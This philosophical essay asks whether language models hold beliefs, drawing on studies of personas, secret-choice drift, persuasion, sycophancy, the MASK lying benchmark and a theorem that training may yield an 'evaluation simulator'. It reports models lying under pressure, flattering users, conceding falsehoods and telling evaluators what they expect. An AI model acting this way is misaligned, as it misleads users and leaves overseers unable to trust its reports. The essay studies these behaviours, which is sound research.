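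Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable, recognisable set of dispositions that we can interpret as a character with fairly coherent beliefs, values and traits. Ryle could have accepted that definition. Beckmann and Butlin also cite evidence that personas have a basis inside the model. In one experiment, a model trained to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files also named Hitler as the dinner guest it would like to invite. They think this happened because the training shifted the model's activations in a direction already associated with malicious behaviour of every kind.

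They consider two ways of treating personas as believers. The believer could be an instance for as long as it plays a certain character, or the model across all the conversations in which it plays that character. On the second view, the Assistant believes across many conversations at once that the Earth is round, and a different character told DeepSeek's user that it is flat.

Such an account needs an independent way to tell when the character has changed. Otherwise, we could defend any claim about what the Assistant believes by attributing every contrary statement to another character. Beckmann and Butlin's directions might help, as might changes in tone and values. But a character shared by all conversations could hold only general beliefs. It could not have an opinion about the kidney patient, since only one instance has read his record.

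It is also unclear whether characters can believe anything. *Fictionalism about Personas* defends the view that a persona is a fictional character generated by the model, and objects that realists, who think the model really has the persona's mental states, can't explain how training would produce those states. If fictionalism is right, the Assistant believes that the Earth is round in the sense in which Hamlet believes that his uncle is a murderer. But unlike Hamlet, who has only the lines written for him, the Assistant can answer new questions and, with the right tools, cancel a skating session. Something real must have the disposition to do these things. The best candidate is the instance that produces the character, so a behaviourist can accept fictionalism about the Assistant and still hold that the instance has beliefs.

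Looking inside the model would not avoid the problem. Beckmann and Butlin report that two directions in a model's activations vary with the persona. One marks claims as true or false, and the other marks how much the model likes a task. When the model plays the Assistant, the second direction is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email, but it is strongly active for phishing when the model plays a malicious character. A probe may therefore read what the current character treats as true.

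A belief about a particular patient, then, seems best attributed to the instance. "The model believes that the Earth is round" is harmless shorthand for what nearly all its instances would reveal in ordinary circumstances.

### Different reasoning, different credences

Even before anyone applies pressure, instances given the same record can reach different opinions because their reasoning differs. Smolin and Wilder measured this effect in Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each case, they sampled five texts in which the model reasoned about, say, how likely a player was to be the werewolf, without being asked for a number. They then continued from each text about five times, asking for a probability each time. With 30 cases, they collected 750 probabilities from each model in each domain.

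About half of the variance in the answers to a single case was associated with the reasoning text. For example, if the probabilities a model gives for one patient typically lie 10 points from their overall average, then the averages for the different reasoning texts typically lie about 7 points from that average, and the individual answers typically lie about 7 points from the average for their own text, since 7² + 7² is roughly 10².

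Smolin and Wilder also gave the model all 16 of their prompts after each reasoning text. They used its probability reports to predict its decisions, and vice versa. The predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when the reports and decisions followed the same reasoning text. But answers that followed one text usually still helped to predict answers that followed another.

The instances of a model tend to have similar opinions, as one would expect from their shared training, but each forms part of its opinion as it reasons. One could define the credence of the model itself as the average over all the reasoning it might produce, but that average may not match the credence of any instance. If half of the reasoning led to 30 per cent and half to 90, the average would be 60 per cent. The average would still help to predict an instance's answer, just as the average opinion of a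 hospital's doctors helps to predict what the next doctor will say.

It is unclear whether half of the variance is a large amount, and Smolin and Wilder did not run this experiment on GPT-5.6 Terra, their most consistent model. A human doctor who could think the case through again from the start might also reach a slightly different figure. But the result still affects what our doctor should do. She should ask in several new conversations if she wants to know what the model generally concludes from such a record, and ask this instance if she wants to know what it will recommend.

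### Was there a choice before the question?

If part of an opinion forms during reasoning, the question that prompts the reasoning may help create it. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that raises this problem in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*. They gave a model ten numbers, or ten things such as animals, and told it to choose one secretly. A second model tried to guess the choice by asking yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy only, asked the first model which option it had chosen.

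The models kept changing the option they named, at least once in nearly every game. A model might name the polar bear first and the panda later, even though all its answers had been true of both. The table shows the percentage of turns on which the choice changed.

| Model | Choosing a number | Choosing an animal or other thing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| Seed-1.6, with reasoning | 29% | 11% |
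| DeepSeek V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, with reasoning | 54% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 71% | 33% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that the models' internal beliefs are unstable. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, replies that there may have been no choice to change. His argument uses a version of the game in which the model must answer the instruction to choose with the single word "DONE":

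1. The model's state after "DONE" depends only on its parameters and the text so far.
2. The text so far is the same in every game, so the state is the same too.
3. When someone later asks for the secret choice, random sampling makes the model name different options in different games.
4. So the difference between the games arose when the model answered, and no earlier choice can explain it.

Shkolnikov tested this with Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and found that they reliably kept to a secret choice once it was in the text. When he only told them to choose, their later answers were spread over the ten options and appeared to drift much as Luo and colleagues had found. When he wrote into the prompt that the secret choice was number 8, the models put about 99.9 per cent of their answer probability on that option, and the drift fell to almost nothing. When he let a model name an option at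 random and left its answer in the conversation, it kept to that option in about 99 per cent of cases.

The argument is convincing about choices that differ from game to game. It doesn't rule out a choice that would be the same in every game with the same text, like Claude's plan to end its line with "rabbit". Random sampling can't explain all the original drift, because Luo and colleagues removed the randomness from the choosing model's answers wherever they could. In those games, the choice changed because the conversation had grown longer.

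A behaviourist might therefore say that the model was disposed to name the polar bear on one turn and the panda on the next, whether or not anyone asked, just as sugar is soluble even in its packet. But the philosopher C. B. Martin described a dead wire attached to a device that makes it live whenever something touches it. Anyone who touched the wire would get a shock, even though it was dead until then. Asking the model about its secret choice may similarly create the disposition that the question is meant to reveal.

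On Ryle's account, we can test whether a model has really chosen the panda by checking whether it answers every question as someone thinking of a panda would. Luo and colleagues trained a Qwen model to keep naming the same option, and the share of turns on which it switched fell from 37 to 14 per cent. But it still contradicted itself in every game, so its steadier reports can't have reflected a choice that reliably guided its other answers.

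The game is an odd test of belief because nothing in the prompt makes one option better than another, whereas the kidney patient's record gives the model reasons to think he is ill. The model may well form a rough opinion from the record and its training before the doctor asks for one, but whether the figure is 65 or 75 per cent may depend on the reasoning that follows her question. To show that the model had already settled on the exact figure, a researcher would have to find it in the activations before the question arrived and show by steering that it affected the answer.

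### How stable must a belief be?

Sokol and colleagues looked for beliefs that ought to be especially hard to shift. People normally keep some beliefs even when they can't answer an argument against them, because so much else they think depends on those beliefs. The researchers tried to talk eight models from 2025 and eight successors from early 2026 out of five propositions: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 4.

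The researchers appealed to friendship, or argued that a model which only repeats its training data can't know anything, but gave the models no evidence against the propositions. The older models usually gave way within three to eight turns. Some newer ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted the appeals to friendship but gave way to philosophical arguments. Typically, a model first conceded that it could not prove its own reasoning sound, then accepted that it could not reject the false claim either. The researchers found at least one approach that worked for every model and proposition.

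Sokol and colleagues take this as evidence that these propositions are not core beliefs for the models. But their criterion is very demanding, because a model failed if it gave way in any one of five conversations, and suspending judgement counted as giving way. They do not report how often models failed, or how often models endorsed the falsehood rather than suspending judgement.

They also didn't test people. They predict that people would more often admit they couldn't answer the argument but keep their belief, and they note that no model did this at the point where it gave way. But a model that had done so would not have counted as giving way. A philosophy student may concede in a seminar that she can't know she has hands, but she has hardly stopped believing it if she then uses them to pick up her coat.

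The experiment has no equivalent of picking up the coat. After a model agreed that 2 + 2 = 5, one could ask it how many chairs two couples need. If it said four, its concession would look like the student's. GPT-4o did more than concede. It described ships fading into haze on a flat sea under a sun like a lamp. As Sokol and colleagues acknowledge, it could have written this while only supposing that the Earth is flat.

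Whether the belief lasts also depends on whether we attribute it to the instance or the model. The instance that gave way may have lost its belief, or never had a firm one. But the next conversation began with the same confident rejection, because nothing a user types changes the model's parameters. A person who talks herself into a conspiracy theory on Monday may still believe it on Tuesday. In this respect, a model's general tendency to say that the Earth is round is more stable than a person's belief, though any one instance's opinion may be less stable.

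A belief doesn't have to last long. Someone can believe for two minutes that the kettle has boiled. A belief should also be open to change, since one that no evidence could change would be a poor guide to action. Change for no good reason does count against belief, such as when the model names a different animal on every turn or changes its answer about the shape of the Earth to please a friend. People do this too, and Smolin and Wilder point out that the way someone asks a question can affect human answers, so it would be unfair to require models to be immune to such effects.

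How stable a model's opinions need to be depends on what someone wants to predict. The doctor needs the model's opinion of her patient to stay the same if she rewords the question or a colleague raises unsupported doubts, at least until she has decided whether to order a test. She can ignore what the model would say after twenty turns of scepticism about knowledge. An agent that runs a skating club all winter needs more stable opinions, or at least needs to record in its files, for the next instance to read, that the ice is thin.

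## Is revealed belief the only notion available?

The doctor can rely on the kidney model's opinion without deciding what that opinion consists in. One could go further and argue that there is nothing more to decide, because revealed belief is the only notion of belief that anybody can use for a language model. The argument goes like this:

1. We should use a notion of belief only if we can get evidence about beliefs of that kind.
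2. For language models, the only evidence is their outputs.
3. We can pick out a state inside a model as a belief only by its effect on outputs.
4. So revealed belief is the only notion of belief we can use for language models.

### Testing the argument

The first premise is reasonable if indirect evidence counts. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of Neptune, which is too faint to see with the naked eye. Astronomers inferred its existence and rough position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846, about one degree from the calculated position. Until then all the evidence concerned Uranus, but the astronomers' claims were about another planet. If the premise required direct observation, they would not have been justified in talking about that planet until Galle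 saw it.

The second premise is true for most people who use language models. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude do not release the models' parameters, so outsiders see only text. Yamin and colleagues point out that their comparison of reports and choices works on such closed models. They also argue that because a researcher supplies the labels when she trains a probe, the probe's output partly reflects her own information, which makes it harder to call that output the model's belief.

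But the premise is false for anyone who has the parameters, including the companies' own staff and everybody who studies an open model such as Llama. They can probe the activations, change them and see what the model does. If the argument worked, the notion of internal belief would be available to an employee but not to a customer talking about the same model. What a model believes shouldn't depend on who has access to it, just as whether a patient has kidney disease doesn't depend on whether his doctor can order a scan.

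Keeling and Street give a good reason to accept something like the third premise. A probe can often tell from a model's activations whether a sentence is true. But it could also do this if the activations encoded desires and the model happened to have stronger desires about true propositions than about false ones. To tell whether a state is a belief or a desire, we have to find out what it does.

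This supports functionalism better than behaviourism. Functionalists also identify beliefs by what they do, but on the usual reading they take beliefs to be inner states. Similarly, arsenic counts as a poison because of its effect on people who swallow it, but the poison is the arsenic in the bottle, not the illness it causes.

A behaviourist might ask what the inner state adds if we identify it by its effects. One answer is that knowing the state helps us predict what would happen if someone changed it. A researcher who has found the state behind the kidney model's "70 per cent" can predict how steering it would shift the model's reports, bets and recommendations, something she might never learn by talking to the model.

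Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because outputs can be evidence for something besides outputs. Keeling and Street discuss an argument of this kind. A language model can navigate a simulated space with text commands such as "move left" and then describe the layout. Perhaps the best explanation is that it has internal states corresponding to degrees of confidence about the space. Keeling and Street think this inference is premature, since the model might only be registering statistical patterns in language that suffice for the task. They may be right, but the two explanations differ on whether the model has such internal states. If revealed belief were the only usable notion, we would have to attribute the same beliefs to the model on either explanation, since its behaviour is the same.

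The argument does support starting with revealed belief as a matter of method, because an outsider who studies a closed model can measure revealed belief but can only make inferences about internal belief. It gives no reason to think that revealed belief is the only kind a model has.

### Studies that measure only outputs

Many researchers follow this method without accepting the argument. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) studies sycophancy, the tendency to agree too readily with the user. It defines a model's beliefs as the probabilities the model gives when asked, and calls them "behavioral commitments". It does not assume that these probabilities correspond to anything inside the model.

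Their difficulty was that a user's opinion can be evidence, so a model that moves towards it may be reasonable rather than sycophantic. They therefore asked for the same probability under three conditions. Suppose a model has read half of a negotiation and must estimate the probability that the negotiation will end in a deal.

- With a new piece of evidence and nobody's opinion, it says 67 per cent.
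- When the prompt adds that an unnamed person expects a deal, it says 72 per cent.
- When the user says "I" expect a deal, it says 85 per cent.

The initial 5-point rise may be a sensible response to another person's opinion. Atwell and colleagues count the further 13 points as sycophancy, because only the source of the opinion has changed. This control is clever but imperfect, since a model could have some reason to think that the user knows more about the case than an unnamed person does.

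Like Chen and colleagues, Atwell and colleagues used Bayes' theorem to work out what each model should have said, given its own other answers. If those answers imply a 67 per cent chance of a deal, the user's opinion has moved the model 18 points away from the right figure. But a model that responds too weakly to evidence might have said 55 per cent. If the user's opinion then moved it to 65, it would be closer to the right figure. Atwell and colleagues found such cases and describe these models as right for the wrong reason.

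Revealed belief is good enough for someone who uses the figures to plan a negotiation, because probabilities that follow the user's hopes are poor guides whatever the cause. But two models could show the same rise from 72 to 85 per cent, one because it has come to expect a deal and the other because it tells the user what he wants to hear while keeping its old opinion. *BASIL* describes both as a shift in belief, because its definition does not distinguish them. A developer who wanted to correct the second model would want to know which of the two had happened.

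Other researchers who measure only outputs do leave room for such a difference. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) inferred from models' diagnoses how heavily each model weighted a missed illness relative to a false alarm. To do this they needed each model's credence, since a model may diagnose an illness either because its credence is high or because it gives missed illnesses a lot of weight. They used the probability the model reported, but only as a proxy for its subjective belief, and they gave each its own symbol, so they treated the two as distinct.

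Yamin and colleagues trusted the models' reports of probabilities more than their reports of preferences. When asked how they weighed the two kinds of error, the models gave answers that described their decisions much less well than weights inferred from their choices did. The reported probabilities may be unreliable too. The researchers tried other ways of asking for them, and added noise to them, and the results barely changed. That is reassuring about small errors in the reports, but less so about a model that systematically misreports its credences.

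Calling these numbers "beliefs" can still start an argument. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), the computer scientist Jessica Hullman recounts a talk about a study with a similar design. The audience objects to "beliefs", then to "subjective distributions", "belief-like representation" and "risk representations", and the speaker settles on "pseudo-probability vectors". When a more sympathetic listener suggests saying only that the model has internal states, another replies, "Internal? But that assumes an inside." Someone also objects when the speaker begins to report that the utility function puts nearly all its weight on "semantic hygiene".

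The dialogue makes fun of the audience, but in the comments below it Hullman says she does not want people to use "beliefs" casually. She thinks the speaker faced a real difficulty. Decision theorists conventionally call the probabilities that an agent reports its beliefs, and she has never seen anyone object when the agent is imaginary and perfectly rational.

Instead of changing vocabulary, the speaker would do better to reply that we expect beliefs to correspond in some way to behaviour, and that researchers can check whether a model's reported probabilities do. The audience has a real objection to the word "belief" if they don't, but otherwise the objectors have to say what else they require. Some clearly require consciousness, which no study of choices could establish.

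One commenter compares the speaker's study with a 1987 paper in which the economist John Rust worked out the model Harold Zurcher used to decide when to replace bus engines. The commenter says Rust's method did not require talking to Zurcher or even knowing that he was human. This is a fair defence of the method, but Zurcher presumably had opinions about engines that his replacement decisions did not reveal, so the method's success does not show that it captures everything he believed.

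### Can a model lie?

Lying is a harder test for revealed belief. A liar says something she believes to be false, intending her listener to accept it. If a model believes whatever it says, it cannot lie. Anyone who wants to test models for honesty therefore needs a notion of belief that allows a model to say something it doesn't believe.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Richard Ren and colleagues get this notion from a comparison between answers. They wrote 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition whose truth they knew, such as that the poverty rate in the United States was above 5 per cent in 2020. (It was 11.4 per cent.) The test has three steps:

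1. Give the model a pressure prompt, which gives it a reason to say something false. It might have to write a press statement for a politician who wants the rate to look lower.
2. Ask about the same proposition three times in a neutral way. If the proposition is a matter of yes or no, ask two indirect questions as well.
3. Use another language model to work out what each answer implies about the proposition, then compare the results.

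If the model's neutral answers all put the rate above 5 per cent and its press statement puts it below, Ren and colleagues count the statement as a lie. If the neutral answers also put it below, they count the model as honest but mistaken. If the neutral answers conflict, Ren and colleagues say the model has no belief about the rate, and so cannot have lied. They count evasive answers separately. When they labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86 per cent of the time.

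They also tried to make sure that the pressure did not change the model's beliefs. They used no prompts with claims of new evidence, since a model that accepted such a claim and repeated it would be sincere. They also left out obvious fiction, because saying in a story that the Moon is made of cheese is not lying.

The test separates honesty from accuracy. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). Among ten leading models in early 2025, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63 per cent of examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 27 per cent. These individual scores are now out of date. *Lies We Can See* (2026) repeated the public part of the test on 12 models that accept images, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high for honesty.

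### Does MASK measure an internal belief?

Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives without pressure, provided that this answer also fits its answers to related questions. This procedure relies only on the model's behaviour and does not examine its internals. But the press statement is behaviour too, so a behaviourist has to explain why the answers given without pressure show what the model believes and the statement does not.

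An interpretationist can explain the false press statement by supposing that the model believes the rate was 11 per cent and tends to write what users ask for. It will then give the right figure when someone simply asks, and a false one in the press statement. A belief that the rate was below 5 per cent would also explain the press statement, but not why the model says 11 per cent when nobody wants it to. The first description is better because it explains everything the model said. Ryle could say something similar about the skater who promises that the ice will hold but keeps near the edge. Revealed belief is therefore compatible with lying, as long as it is based on much more behaviour than the statement in question.

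As a further check, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o a follow-up question after it had answered the pressure prompts. The question was meant to remove the pressure, and in effect asked whether the model stood by its answer. The replies matched the researchers' own labels in 84 per cent of cases, which they take to show that the test picks out lies the model acknowledges. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model can read its earlier answer and recognise that it is false, as it could with anyone else's, without having known this when it wrote the answer.

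The follow-up does have one advantage over the main test, which puts the pressure and the neutral questions in separate prompts. If beliefs belong to individual instances, the main test compares what one instance says with what several others believe. This is harmless for widely known facts, because nearly all instances agree about them, but the main test would be a poor way to tell whether one instance had lied about an opinion it formed while reasoning.

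In one of the benchmark's six kinds of example, Ren and colleagues ask the model no neutral questions. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that the instructions in these cases give the model the facts privately and encourage it to tell the user something else. The researchers take the model to believe what it has read, which is a sensible inference from its input. So even a test that never examines the model's internals can use evidence other than its outputs.

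Researchers can add internal evidence to the test. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that three ways of steering Llama 3.3 70B raised its honesty score from 54 per cent to between 76 and 81 per cent. So something in the activations affects whether the model's answers under pressure match its neutral answers. The score still comes from comparing answers, and the steering does not show that the neutral answers express an inner belief.

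*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that MASK also misses some lies, because it checks each response against a single proposition and models often lie about something else. In one example, the proposition was that a church's staff knew about rodents there. A model could say nothing false about that and still deceive its listener in other ways. When another model read the full transcripts, it often found lies in responses that MASK had labelled honest. These missed lies matter less for comparing the honesty of different models, which was the benchmark's main purpose.

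The most serious limit is that the neutral questions reveal what a model believes only if it answers sincerely when there is no pressure. Smolin and Wilder note that the benchmark presupposes beliefs that researchers can elicit, and they offer their own method to check whether a model has them. That method would detect a model whose neutral answers did not fit its decisions, but neither test would detect one that always misreported its belief in the same way and acted on the false report.

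### The impossibility result

Training could produce a model that misleads people even when it is under no pressure. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is to train a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers cannot observe. Friedl and colleagues prove that a large class of training methods cannot guarantee honest reporting.

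Friedl and colleagues give an example in which developers train an agent to say whether pieces of computer code are correct, and a human engineer judges its answers. She makes no mistakes during training, so the agent gets full marks whether it learns to say if the code is correct or to say what she would say. The two policies differ only on code with a fault too subtle for her to notice. An honest agent that had spotted the fault would call the code incorrect, while the other kind of agent, which they call an evaluation simulator, would call it correct.

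Their theorem has several assumptions:

- The training method is indifferent between agents that do as well as possible in every training situation, so it may produce any of them.
- The evaluator rewards answers that match her own best guess. She is always right during training, but would be wrong in at least one situation outside it.
- The agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables and understand the questions in the same way, and the agent makes no mistakes about what it directly observes.

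Given these assumptions, training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof rests mainly on the fact that both perform perfectly in training, so an indifferent method won't favour the honest one. A companion theorem reaches a stronger conclusion for the case where the engineer does make mistakes in training. If her mistakes follow a pattern that an agent can learn, every agent that does as well as possible will be dishonest, because copying them gets more reward.

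The main theorem does not show that dishonesty is likely, because it depends mostly on the assumption of indifference. Real training methods may favour some agents over others, such as simpler ones, and nobody knows whether this would favour honest agents. The theorem also concerns best guesses rather than credences, so an agent that is 51 per cent sure the code is correct and one that is 99 per cent sure both count as honest if they say "correct".

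At first the result seems to favour internal belief. Friedl and colleagues count an answer as honest if it is the most probable one according to the agent's model of the world, which need not match what the agent says. If the agent believed whatever it said, the evaluation simulator would be honest by definition and there would be no problem to solve. MASK's neutral questions would not help either, because the simulator would call the faulty code correct every time, even without pressure, and this answer would count as its belief under MASK.

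A behaviourist can reply that the proof never requires an inner state. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a map from situations to policies, which specifies only how the agent would act in each situation. Ryle would call this a set of dispositions. The honest agent and the simulator have different dispositions, although training does not bring out the difference. Even the agent's model of the world need not be a separate thing inside it. Friedl and colleagues rely on a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that, roughly, an agent able to act well however its surroundings changed must have learned how they work. Friedl and colleagues allow that the agent may represent this only implicitly, and they try to avoid any contentious theory of belief.

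This reply seems right, so the result counts against equating belief with the answers people have seen, but not against a broader notion of revealed belief. Suppose the agent also has to choose programs to run for another task, and it avoids the faulty one that it told the engineer was correct. Its choice would reveal that it thinks the code is faulty. If the agent would not act in any situation as though the code were faulty, a behaviourist would say that it has no such belief and that there is nothing to elicit. Someone who thinks belief is internal could still suspect that the agent has the belief, and would look for it in the activations.

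The result gives developers a practical reason to look inside the model, since it concerns training methods that depend only on what the agent does. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback. But a probe can be ambiguous in the same way. If researchers train it on code that the engineer has labelled correctly, it may learn to read either the model's opinion of the code or the model's prediction of what she will say. They could separate the two by planting faults that she is bound to miss and checking how the probe classifies them. They could also use these faults to test the model's answers, without looking inside it.
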